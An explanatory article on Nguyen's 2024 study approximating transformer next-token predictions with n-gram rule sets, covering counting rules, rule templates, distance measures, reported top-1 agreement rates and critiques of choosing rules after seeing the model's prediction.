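# Approximating transformer next-token predictions with sets of statistical rules

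## N-grams, transformers and the idea of approximation by rules

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights), and it is hard to tell from the weights why a transformer rates one continuation above another. An older type of language model, which is much easier to follow, counts how often each word came after the preceding few words in a body of text and uses the proportions as probabilities. Approximating a transformer with statistical rules means reproducing its predictions as closely as possible with counts of this kind, taken from the transformer's training text. Nguyen (2024) attempted this systematically in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, starting from the question of how a transformer uses the preceding text to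 predict what comes next.

Both types of model work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The context is the sequence of tokens before the one being predicted. Given a context, a model produces a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1. After "She opened the", for example, a model might give "door" 0.4, "box" 0.2 and "window" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.3 across all the other tokens. The greedy prediction is the token with the highest probability, here "door". Two models can make the same greedy prediction from very different distributions. If one gives "door" 0.95 and the other gives it 0.2 and every other token less, both predict "door".

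### Predicting by counting

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last of them from the n−1 before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, show the counting on a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times. "Am" follows it twice and "do" once, so a 2-gram (bigram) model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I", "do" 1/3, and every other word zero. In general, for a context C of n−1 tokens and a candidate token t,

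P(t | C) = count(C followed by t) / count(C).

A unigram model (n = 1) ignores the context and predicts the next token from overall word frequencies. A trigram model (n = 3) uses the last two tokens.

Longer contexts improve the predictions of n-gram models, up to a point. Jurafsky and Martin report results for unigram, bigram and trigram models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, fell from 962 for the unigram model to 170 for the bigram model and 109 for the trigram model.

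Long contexts are a problem for n-gram models because they rarely recur. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10^17 possible 4-grams, and the works can contain at most one in 800 billion of them. Only a handful of words follow "It cannot be" in Shakespeare, and when a 4-gram model built on his works generated a sentence from that opening, it reproduced part of a line from *King John*. More text reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the n-gram tables grow quickly. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a complete 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 terabytes. Builders of n-gram models have mostly stopped at n = 5 for this reason.

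Sparse counts cause two failures. If the context occurs in the training text but is never followed there by the token that actually comes next, the model gives that token zero probability. If the context never occurs in the training text, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no prediction.

Smoothing deals with the first failure by moving some probability from continuations that occurred to ones that did not. The crudest method adds one to every count. Jurafsky and Martin try it on a small set of restaurant queries with a vocabulary of 1,446 words, where "to" follows "want" 608 times out of 927, a probability of 0.66. Adding one lowers the probability to 609/2,373, or 0.26, a large distortion caused by giving probability to words that people do not say after "want". Interpolation, a gentler method, takes a weighted average of the unigram, bigram and trigram estimates. A more refined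 scheme, modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, became the usual baseline around 2000.

Backoff means falling back to a shorter context. In the three-sentence corpus "eggs I" never occurs, so a trigram model has no counts for what follows it. Dropping "eggs" leaves "I", and the counts for "I" give 2/3 and 1/3 as before. Textbook backoff also shortens the context when the context occurs but the particular next token never follows it, which requires a correction to make the probabilities add up to 1. Liu and colleagues shorten the context only when all of it is absent from the training text, which gives a proper distribution without correction. Nguyen uses the same version as a baseline and omits smoothing for simplicity.

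### From letter counts to neural networks

N-gram modeling is more than a century old. On 23 January 1913 the mathematician A. A. Markov presented an analysis of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, as American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013) recounts. He had sorted 20,000 letters into vowels and consonants and calculated how likely a vowel was given the one or two letters before it, which amounts to a bigram and a trigram model with a vocabulary of two. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used n-grams of English words to generate sentences.

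Starting in 1956, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that models of this kind, whatever their use in engineering, could not fully account for what people know about grammar. According to Jurafsky and Martin, his arguments led many linguists to ignore statistical models for decades. Engineers revived the models in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University independently built speech recognizers that used n-grams. The IBM group was the first to use the term "language model" for the technology.

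Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons why neural networks later displaced n-grams. First, the number of parameters in an n-gram model grows exponentially with n. Second, an n-gram model can apply its counts only where the same words appear again, so counting what follows "the tired dog" doesn't help it predict what follows "the weary dog". A neural network represents words as lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings have similar lists, so training on one phrase also changes the predictions for the other.

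Neural models replaced n-gram models largely because they do not depend on exact matches, so it is an open question whether rules that count exact matches can reproduce the predictions of neural models.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer turns a context into a next-token distribution in a fixed series of steps.

1. The embedding replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The model also takes account of where each token stands in the sequence.

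2. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at a position is its residual stream.

3. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head takes the average of (transformed) vectors with those weights and adds the outcome to the residual stream. It is a weighted look back over the context, and the weights depend on the tokens. After "Roxy loved to", one head might put most of its weight on "loved" and almost none on "Roxy".

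4. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. They transform the vector there in a nonlinear way and add the result, without drawing on any other position.

5. The unembedding converts the final vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities.

The model in most of Nguyen's experiments has 160 million weights, with 12 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and vectors of 896 numbers. This is very small by current standards.

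At each position in the training text, the model produces a probability distribution over the next token, and the training program scores it by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a score of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average score over the text is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's weights little by little to reduce it. Nguyen's 160-million-weight model reached a loss of about 1.11 on children's stories that were not part of its training, which means it gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 0.33 (e^−1.11).

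Cross-entropy is also the reason to expect any link between a transformer and a table of counts. Suppose a context C occurs many times in the training text. Its share of the total loss is

−Σ count(C followed by t) × log P(t | C),

summed over all tokens t. The distribution that makes this sum smallest is exactly the n-gram formula, count(C followed by t) / count(C). If "am" follows twice and "do" once, no prediction does better on those three occasions than 2/3 and 1/3. So, for contexts that recur often, training pushes a transformer towards the counts.

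The argument is much weaker for most contexts. A transformer takes in far more than two or three tokens (up to 2,048 in Nguyen's experiments), and a context of even a few dozen tokens is usually unique in the training text. The count formula then assigns probability 1 to the one token that followed it. A model that matched the formula everywhere would have memorized its training text and would do badly on new text. This is overfitting, and the usual way to detect it is to keep some text out of training and measure the loss on it. As long as the loss falls on both the training text and the held-out text, the model is learning something that carries over to new text. If the held-out loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting. A transformer that predicts new text well must therefore rely on something other than the count for the full context, and counts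 for parts of the context are an obvious candidate.

### Two ways to look for rules

In this line of research, a rule is a function that turns a context into a next-token distribution by counting matches in the training text. The ordinary trigram model is one such rule. Others keep some tokens of the context, drop some and replace some with a wildcard that matches any token. The question is whether rules like these can reproduce a transformer's predictions.

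One approach treats the model as a black box. The researcher gives it a context, records its next-token distribution, computes what each of many rules would have predicted, and measures how close the closest rule's prediction is. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works in principle for a transformer of any size. However, it requires the training text, which many developers do not release.

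Nguyen takes this approach and distinguishes describing a prediction from explaining it. Describing it means finding a rule that fits after the fact, while explaining it would also require knowing in advance which rule will fit, and why. His method only describes predictions. This is a substantial limitation, because someone who can choose among hundreds of rules after seeing the prediction will sometimes find a good match by luck. He notes that the method also leaves out whatever a transformer picks up from its prompt alone. For example, some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, and a count over the training text cannot capture that.

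The other approach reads rules from the weights. Attention heads and MLP layers add their results to the residual stream, and the unembedding turns the total into scores. In a shallow transformer, especially one without MLP layers, one can follow a single path through this sum and multiply the weights along it to get a table of how much one token raises or lowers the score of another. Some of these tables resemble bigram statistics, and others contain skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current one together shift the probability of the next. This comes closer to an explanation because the rule is part of the computation that produces the prediction. The approach quickly becomes harder with depth because later layers operate on the combined output of earlier ones.

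Both approaches predate transformers. In *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991) described RuleNet, a network that learned to manipulate strings of symbols according to condition-action rules. At several points in training, they extracted explicit rules from the network, put them back into it and resumed training. They reported that, trained this way, the network learned and generalized better than alternative neural networks.

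Most of the later work surveyed in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) concerned networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. The typical method was to divide the possible internal states into a finite number of regions, feed the network many inputs, record which region led to which, and write the result as a finite-state machine, a diagram of states with arrows between them. Jacobsson found only one method that used just the network's inputs and outputs, without looking at its internal state.

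His survey also distinguishes fidelity, which is how well the extracted rules mimic the network, from accuracy, which is how well they handle new examples of the task. In some early experiments the extracted machine classified new strings better than the network it came from, so its fidelity cannot have been perfect. Those networks had been trained on strings from a small finite-state grammar, and the extraction could recover that grammar exactly, without the network's errors. No such small grammar is known for natural language.

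With transformers, the corresponding measures are top-1 agreement and top-1 accuracy. Top-1 agreement is how often a rule and the model rank the same token first. Top-1 accuracy is how often a predictor ranks first the token that follows in the text. When a rule makes the same mistake as the model, the prediction counts toward agreement but not accuracy.

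## Building the rules and picking the best match for each prediction

Nguyen's black-box method builds the rules by editing the last few tokens of the context in up to several hundred ways and looking up what followed each edited version in the training text. Most of his experiments use TinyStories, 480 million tokens of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote from templated prompts. Small models can learn these stories well, and counting their n-grams takes little compute. He ran supporting experiments on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

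### Rule templates

A rule template has one symbol for each of the last few context tokens, and its final symbol applies to the most recent token. A plus (`+`) keeps the token, a minus (`−`) deletes it, and an asterisk (`*`) replaces it with a wildcard, which matches any single token. Tokens further back than the template reaches drop out as well. What remains is a search pattern, which Nguyen calls the rule context. The rule finds every match for the pattern in the training text and gives each token t the probability

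P(t | C) = count(pattern followed by t) / count(pattern followed by any token).

If the template consists only of pluses, this is the ordinary n-gram formula.

The template `+−*+` turns "found an icy hill", a phrase from a held-out story that Nguyen uses as an example, into the pattern "found * hill". It keeps "found", deletes "an", replaces "icy" with a wildcard and keeps "hill". The pattern matches any three consecutive tokens that start with "found" and end with "hill", such as "found the hill". It doesn't match the original phrase, which has two tokens between "found" and "hill". In an invented example where the training stories contain 50 matches, followed by a period 20 times, "and" 15 times and a comma 15 times, the rule gives the period a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each.

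Deleting a token makes its neighbors adjacent, while a wildcard keeps the position and lets any token fill it. For "the tired dog", `+−+` matches "the dog" and `+*+` matches "the * dog". The difference is larger at the end of a template. For "found an icy hill", `++−−` collects the tokens that came directly after "found an", which would mostly be adjectives and nouns. `++**` skips two tokens after "found an" and collects what came next, which is a more sensible guess at what follows "hill" because many things one finds take two words to name.

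The three operations loosely imitate attention. Keeping a token corresponds to giving it a positive attention weight, and deleting it corresponds to giving it no attention. Replacing it with a wildcard corresponds to what Nguyen calls semantic invariance, where the prediction after "the tired dog" might hardly change if "tired" were replaced by "brown" or "furry". He imagines an attention head that passes on the same information for many different tokens.

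Templates resemble attention only partly. Attention weights vary continuously, while a template either keeps a token or doesn't. A transformer also takes token positions into account, so a head that ignores "tired" doesn't move "the" next to "dog". And a wildcard averages over every token that has filled the slot, weighted by frequency, even those that have nothing in common with the original. Nguyen describes the wildcard as a crude but generally applicable way to capture the effect.

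The wildcard is crude but can be useful. The tokenizer splits "Roxy" into two tokens, "R" and "oxy", and few training stories mention anyone of that name. When the held-out story reaches "Roxy loved to", the best-fitting rule searches for ". * loved to", which has 279,605 matches. Its template deletes one token of the name and replaces the other with a wildcard, so the rule matches sentences that begin "She loved to" or "Tom loved to". Both the transformer and the rule rank "play" first, although the story continues with "climb".

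### Three rule sets and a baseline

Nguyen groups the templates into three rule sets, each with a maximum context length M, which he varies from 1 to 7.

- The suffix set allows only pluses. Its rules are ordinary n-gram models that use the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to the last M.
- The subgram set allows pluses and minuses. Its rules use any selection of the last M tokens, in their original order, as if the selected tokens had been adjacent.
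- The full set, which he labels "all", also allows wildcards.

All three rule sets include the unigram rule, which uses no context. Every suffix rule is also a subgram rule, and every subgram rule belongs to the full set.

The larger sets matter most on new text. A run of seven tokens from a held-out story often doesn't occur in the training text, so the longest suffix rules have no counts. Suffix rules can only deal with this by dropping the oldest tokens, including ones that may be informative. The larger sets can skip a rare token in the middle and keep what comes before it. After "Roxy loved to", the best-fitting suffix rule matches "loved to" (546,806 matches). The full set's ". * loved to" also requires that a sentence began just before, which leaves about half as many matches.

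For comparison, Nguyen includes a single backoff rule for each M, which starts from the last M tokens of the context. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses the same kind of backoff in a mathematical study of models that learn from text produced by earlier models. The paper uses n-gram models because researchers can compute and inspect all their probabilities, and it does not claim that they are realistic models of transformers.

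In any context, the backoff rule makes the same prediction as the longest suffix rule that has a match. So the best-fitting suffix rule is always at least as close to the transformer's prediction as the backoff rule. For the same reason, moving from the suffix set to the subgram set, moving from there to the full set, or raising M never increases the distance to the best-fitting rule.

The rules in a set can use only the last M tokens, no matter how many templates the set contains. After "One day," in the example story, the transformer correctly ranks the first half of "Roxy" highest, but the best-fitting rule ranks "she" highest. The name last appeared more than fifteen tokens earlier, so no rule with M = 7 could use it, while the transformer had the whole story so far.

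### How many rules there are

There are 3,280 possible templates with three symbols and lengths from 0 to 7. Many of them describe the same rule, for two reasons Nguyen gives in a footnote.

Some templates are redundant, for two reasons. First, a template may as well start with a plus. A minus at the front changes nothing, because tokens before the template are dropped anyway. A wildcard at the front only requires that some token precede the rest of the pattern, which is true except at the very beginning of a sequence. Second, the order of minuses and wildcards between two pluses doesn't matter. With five tokens, `+−*++` and `+*−++` both keep the first token, allow any one token after it, and keep the last two. This is why the template for ". * loved to" could delete either half of "Roxy". The order doesn't matter after the last plus either, so `+−*` and `+*−` produce the same pattern.

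This makes it possible to count the distinct rules. Cut a template into blocks, each consisting of a plus and the symbols that follow it up to the next plus. In a block of length b, only the number of wildcards matters, and it can be anything from 0 to b−1, so there are b possibilities. Let a(L) be the number of distinct rules with templates of length exactly L. The first block has some length b between 1 and L, and the remaining L−b symbols form a shorter template, which gives

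a(L) = 1·a(L−1) + 2·a(L−2) + … + L·a(0), with a(0) = 1 for the unigram rule.

For example, there are a(3) = 1·3 + 2·1 + 3·1 = 8 rules of length 3: `+++`, `++−`, `++*`, `+−+`, `+*+`, `+−−`, `+−*` and `+**`. The full set for a given M contains all the rules of length 0 to M, so its size is a(0) + a(1) + … + a(M).

| M | Suffix set | Subgram set | Rules of length exactly M | Full set | Full set as printed by Nguyen |
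|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 | 34 | 34 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 55 | 89 | 89 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 144 | 233 | 233 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 377 | 610 | 378 |

The calculation reproduces Nguyen's figures for M = 1 to 6. For M = 7 it gives 610, but his footnote has 378 in both the preprint and the published version. This is probably an addition error, because 378 is the number of rules of length exactly 7 plus the unigram rule, with lengths 1 to 6 left out. If his experiments used the set that his definition describes, the error doesn't affect his results, and he chose the best of 610 rules for each prediction, not 378.

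### Counting matches in the training text

Nguyen joins all the stories into one long sequence, with a marker at the start of each story, and cuts the sequence into pieces of 2,048 tokens. The transformer trains on these pieces, so he counts n-grams within them. He moves a window of n tokens along each piece one token at a time, adding one to the count for the n-gram in the window at each position. He doesn't count n-grams that cross a cut, because the transformer doesn't train on the two sides together.

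He discards every n-gram that has the start marker anywhere except in the first position, so no n-gram runs from the end of one story into the next. This matches the transformer's training, in which each token could attend only to tokens from the same story.

The marker counts as a token that rules can keep, which gives them good statistics for how stories begin. "Once" follows it in 1,426,581 of its 2,118,438 matches in TinyStories, so the bigram rule gives "Once" a probability of about 0.67 at the start of a story.

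A distributed system counted the n-grams, and the counts were stored in SQL databases. Rules with seven tokens of context need n-grams of up to eight tokens, because the n-gram also includes the predicted token. Each of the eight tables for TinyStories holds n-grams of one length. At most one n-gram of a given length starts at each of the dataset's 480 million tokens, so each table has at most 480 million rows, and the eight together have at most about 3.8 billion. The actual number is lower because repeated n-grams share a row.

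Deletions and wildcards require no extra tables. A template that deletes a token is handled by looking up a shorter n-gram, and one with a wildcard by adding up the counts from all matching rows. For instance, the count for "found * hill" followed by a period is the sum of the counts for all 4-grams that start with "found" and end with "hill" and a period. Nguyen has released his training datasets and n-gram statistics, so others can repeat the counts without rebuilding the tables.

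The rules use no smoothing, so a pattern with a single match gives one token a probability of 1, and a pattern with no match drops out of the comparison.

Many rules in the full set make nearly identical predictions. After "Once upon a time", the best-fitting suffix rule searches for "upon a time", which has 1,258,881 matches. The best-fitting rule in the full set searches for "upon * time", which has 1,258,929. The wildcard adds only 48 matches to more than a million, so the two distributions can hardly differ. The choice between them therefore reveals little about the transformer. For example, it doesn't show that the transformer ignores the "a".

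### Measuring the distance between two predictions

To find the best-fitting rule, one needs a measure of how far apart two next-token distributions are. Nguyen uses the variational distance,

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|,

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is the amount of probability one would have to move from some tokens to others to turn p into q. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions that share no tokens have a distance of 1.

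A more common choice in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)).

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. KL(p‖q) is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under p. A transformer gives every token at least a tiny probability, while a rule gives zero to every token that never followed its pattern. KL(transformer‖rule) is therefore infinite for almost every rule, including very good ones, which leaves little choice but to put the rule's distribution first.

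KL(rule‖transformer) is finite but has no upper limit, unlike the variational distance, which can't exceed 1. A few bad cases can therefore dominate an average of KL divergences. Suppose the divergence is 0.1 at each of 99 positions, and at one more position the rule is certain of a token to which the transformer gives a probability of 0.0001. The divergence there is 9.2 (with natural logarithms), almost as much as the total of 9.9 for the other 99 positions.

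Nguyen also tried the L∞ distance, the largest difference in probability for any single token. This distance can be misleadingly small when both distributions are spread over many tokens. If one distribution is uniform over 1,000 tokens and the other is uniform over 1,000 different tokens, their L∞ distance is only 0.001, although they have no tokens in common and their variational distance is 1. At the start of training, a transformer spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so the L∞ distance would make many poor rules look close. For trained models the problem mostly disappears, and choosing rules by L∞ distance even raised top-1 agreement on TinyStories by about one percentage point. Nguyen kept the variational distance for his main results to use the same measure throughout. The Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric and bounded relative of the KL divergence, gave similar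 results.

The variational distance has weaknesses too. It treats all tokens as equally different, so moving probability from "slept" to "napped" counts as much as moving it to "seven". It also doesn't account for ranking, so two distributions can be close but have different top tokens.

For that reason, and because a distance of 0.3 has no obvious everyday meaning, Nguyen also reports top-1 agreement (he calls it "top-1 accuracy"). Let top(p) be the set of tokens to which p gives its highest probability. For one prediction,

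agreement(p, q) = |top(p) ∩ top(q)| / |top(p) ∪ top(q)|,

which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Without ties, each set has one member and the agreement is either 1 or 0. Ties are common for rules with few matches. If a pattern has two matches, one followed by "slept" and the other by "ran", both tokens share first place. A transformer that ranks "slept" first then has an agreement of 1/2 with the rule. The reported rate is the average over all positions in the test text.

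### Choosing the rule

At each position, Nguyen computes the distance between the transformer's distribution and that of every rule in the set. The rule with the smallest distance is the best-fitting rule. He measures agreement for this rule only after choosing it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The context is "the tired dog", and only "slept", "ran" and "barked" can follow. Rule A searches for "the tired dog" and finds four matches, three followed by "slept" and one by "ran". Rule B searches for "the * dog" and finds 100 matches, 25 followed by "slept", 40 by "ran" and 35 by "barked".

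| | slept | ran | barked | Variational distance from model | Same top token as model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | | |
| Rule A: "the tired dog" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | yes |
| Rule B: "the * dog" | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | no |

For rule A the differences are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, and half their sum is 0.30. For rule B they are 0.20, 0 and 0.20, and half their sum is 0.20. Rule B therefore fits best, although it ranks "ran" first and the model ranks "slept" first. B is also closer to the model under the other measures. The L∞ distance is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, and KL(rule‖model) is 0.27 for A and 0.15 for B. KL(model‖rule) is 0.14 for B and infinite for A, because A gives "barked" zero probability.

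If the set had contained only rule A, the distance would have been larger and the agreement would have been 1 instead of 0. Adding rules can never increase the distance to the best-fitting rule, but it can lower top-1 agreement at a given position. An agreement rate measured this way also understates how often at least one rule in the set has the same top token as the model.

The same thing happens in the rhinoceros story after "Roxy loved to climb. She". The transformer ranks "would" first. The rule that best fits this prediction uses the pattern "loved * climb * She", which has 114 matches, and ranks "climbed" first. The story happens to continue with "climbed".

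Most importantly, Nguyen chooses the rule after the transformer has made its prediction, and the choice depends on that prediction. The context and the counts alone don't determine that rule B is the best fit for "the tired dog". If further training changed the model's probabilities to 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, rule A would be at a distance of 0.10 and rule B at 0.40, so A would become the best-fitting rule even though the context and the training text were the same. Nguyen makes the choice separately for every context and every model, except where he compares several training runs.

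A rule set, unlike the backoff rule, can't predict text on its own. The backoff rule depends only on the context and the training text, so anyone with the counts could write down its prediction before running the transformer. Someone with the 610 rules would have 610 candidate predictions, many of them contradictory, and no instructions for choosing among them. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) avoids this choice. For each n from 1 to 5, it uses the model's own training data to compute backoff-based n-gram probabilities for the words of a text, then correlates their logarithms with the model's log-probabilities. No n-gram model gains an advantage from being selected word by word, but the correlation also can't show whether a different rule would have fitted each individual prediction better.

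Choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's prediction also favors some rules with almost no evidence behind them. A rule with one match puts all its probability on one token, so its distance from the model is 1 minus the model's probability for that token. When the transformer is nearly certain of that token, such a rule can beat one with thousands of matches and a more even spread. After "Roxy loved", for instance, the best-fitting rule searches for "oxy * loved", which has a single match in 480 million tokens. The transformer and the rule both rank "to" first, but it is hard to believe that the transformer owes its prediction to that one passage when "loved to" occurs more than half a million times. Nguyen prints the best-fitting rule for each of the first 56 positions of this story. Four of these rules have only one match, and ten have three or fewer.

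## The agreement rates reported and how to judge them

When the rules can use the last seven tokens, the best-fitting rule and the transformer rank the same token first at 78% of positions in held-out children's stories and at 65% of positions in held-out Wikipedia text. Nguyen measured both rates by choosing the rule for each position after seeing the transformer's prediction. The rates therefore depend both on how closely the transformer's predictions resemble n-gram counts and on how much choosing freely among hundreds of rules raises agreement. A single fixed rule agrees with the transformer about 21 percentage points less often.

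### The measurements

Nguyen trained the 160-million-weight model on TinyStories for four epochs (passes through the 480 million tokens) and tested it on 100 random held-out stories, about 22,000 tokens. He trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on Wikipedia for one epoch of 4.4 billion tokens and tested it on ten held-out sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

The table gives top-1 agreement in percent for rules that use at most the last M tokens. The last column gives the average variational distance from the transformer's prediction at M = 7.

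| Text | Rules | M = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Distance at M = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Full set | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 0.274 |
| | Subgram set | 30.0 | 44.5 | 53.1 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 0.335 |
| | Suffix set | 30.0 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 0.381 |
| | Backoff rule | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 0.466 |
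| Wikipedia | Full set | 24.3 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 0.388 |
| | Subgram set | 24.3 | 39.0 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 58.3 | 0.440 |
| | Suffix set | 24.3 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 0.483 |
| | Backoff rule | 24.3 | 36.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 0.600 |

At M = 1 the only candidates are the bigram and unigram rules, and the unigram rule is the better fit too rarely to affect the averages. Deletions and wildcards make almost no difference at M = 2, but their effect is larger at M = 7. On TinyStories, the full set's lead over the suffix set grows from 0.4 points at M = 2 to 12.4 points at M = 7.

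The paper's abstract gives higher rates, 79% and 68%. Nguyen got these (78.9% and 67.7% before rounding) by choosing the rule with the smallest L∞ distance instead of the smallest variational distance. The change helps only when there are many rules to choose from. On Wikipedia, it raises agreement by 2.7 points for the full set and 0.7 points for the subgram set, and lowers it by 0.1 points for the suffix set. It probably helps because the L∞ distance is the largest difference for any single token, which usually involves one of the most probable tokens, so minimizing it comes closer to selecting for agreement directly.

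Random error is probably small for TinyStories. With 22,000 independent positions, the standard error of a 78% rate would be about 0.3 percentage points. Positions within a story are not independent, so the real error is somewhat larger. The error could be much larger for Wikipedia, because ten sequences are a small sample of such varied text. Comparisons between rule sets are more reliable than the individual rates because all the sets are tested on the same positions.

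The difference between the two datasets is harder to interpret because, as Nguyen points out, two factors work against each other. Wikipedia is more complex, which makes prediction harder, but its training text is about nine times as long and contains more n-grams, so more rules match. Having more candidate rules can by itself raise agreement.

### Comparing agreement with the model's own accuracy

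Nguyen calls 78% "perhaps a remarkably high figure" because the transformer's top-1 accuracy on the held-out stories is only 69.6%. On Wikipedia it is 54.9%.

The transformer's first choice matches the actual next token at 69.6% of positions in the held-out stories (its top-1 accuracy), and it matches the best-fitting rule's prediction 8.4 points more often. Since the transformer and the rule can both be correct at no more than 69.6% of positions, they must share a wrong answer at 8.4% or more, which is at least a quarter of the transformer's errors. On Wikipedia the corresponding minimum is 10.1% of positions, or a little over a fifth of the errors. Unless these matches are luck, the rules capture something about the transformer beyond the fact that both often predict the text correctly.

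The backoff rule, which predicts from the longest match in the training text, falls short of this standard. It matches the transformer's top prediction at 56.7% of positions on TinyStories and 43.9% on Wikipedia, less often than the actual next token does. On Wikipedia, the rule is also further from the transformer's full distribution, with an average distance of 0.600, compared with 0.562 for a distribution that puts all its probability on the actual next token.

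The rule was chosen using the transformer's prediction, so the 78% and 69.6% figures are not evidence that imitating the transformer is easier than predicting the text.

The remaining distances are large. A distance of 0.274 means that, on average, one would have to move more than a quarter of the rule's probability to match the transformer's distribution. Tokens sampled from the two distributions would differ at least about 27% of the time, however the two draws were coordinated, and at least about 39% of the time on Wikipedia.

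Two distributions at a distance of 0.274 can easily have different top tokens. Changing which token comes first requires moving probability equal to at least half of the leading token's margin over the second. If the transformer gives "play" 0.5 and "eat" 0.2, any rule at a distance below 0.15 must also rank "play" first. At a distance of 0.274, the top tokens are guaranteed to match only if the margin is more than 0.548. High agreement is therefore easiest to achieve where the transformer is confident, and it is a poor measure of how well the rules reproduce the less likely continuations.

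### What a fixed rule achieves and what choice adds

At M = 7, the full set's agreement exceeds the backoff rule's by 21.3 points on TinyStories and 21.1 points on Wikipedia. Readers can use the table to divide this gap into steps.

| Step at M = 7 | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Backoff rule alone | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Choosing freely among suffix rules | +8.9 points | +8.9 points |
| Allowing deletions | +5.5 points | +5.5 points |
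| Allowing wildcards | +6.9 points | +6.7 points |
| Full set | 78.0% | 65.0% |

The first gain, 8.9 points, comes entirely from having more rules to choose from, because the suffix set differs from the backoff rule only in that it allows a shorter suffix when that fits better. Deletions and wildcards add new statistics as well as more options, so the table can't show how much of the remaining gain of about 12 points comes from having more options.

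On Wikipedia, the backoff rule does not improve with more than four tokens of context. Its agreement is 43.9% at both M = 4 and M = 7, while its average distance from the transformer rises slightly, from 0.597 to 0.600. Over the same range, the full set grows from 34 rules to 610, and its agreement rises from 54.4% to 65.0%. A plausible explanation is that long matches are informative in some contexts and accidental in others, and that the transformer has learned to tell them apart. But agreement would also rise with a more varied set of rules if the additional matches were mostly luck.

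The 21-point gap probably overstates how much choosing among rules contributes, because the backoff rule is a weak example of a fixed rule. It uses the longest match even if it occurs only once, and it doesn't smooth the counts. A fixed rule that interpolated between long and short contexts would probably agree with the transformer more often.

Better counting can improve predictions only up to a point. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compared different predictors on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, giving each the same number of context tokens. Transformers and other large neural models reached nearly the same loss at each context length, which suggests that this loss is close to the best possible. Count-based predictors, including smoothed n-grams, did worse as the context grew. A tree-gram, a neural network that merges neighboring tokens step by step into a summary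 of the context, roughly matched the large neural models up to n = 8, or seven tokens of context. So the last seven tokens contain information that neural networks can use but exact counts don't capture. Das and colleagues measured loss rather than agreement, but their result helps explain why a fixed counting rule stops improving while the transformer still benefits from more context.

### A rule set that always agrees

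Nguyen himself describes a rule set for which top-1 agreement is meaningless. It contains one rule for each of the about 32,700 tokens in the vocabulary, and each rule gives its token a probability of 1 in every context. The rule for the transformer's top token always fits best, so top-1 agreement is 100% even though the rules contain no statistics about language.

Nguyen answers that such crude rules do not generally come close to the transformer's full distribution. If the transformer divides its probability evenly among n tokens, the closest one-token rule is at a distance of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.9 for ten. With n-gram rules, the average distance on TinyStories falls from 0.738 at M = 1 to 0.274 at M = 7 for the full set. He takes this as evidence that the larger sets approximate the predictions better.

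This answer is only partly convincing. Adding rules never increases the smallest distance, so the reported drop counts as evidence only as far as it exceeds the drop that the same number of uninformative rules would produce.

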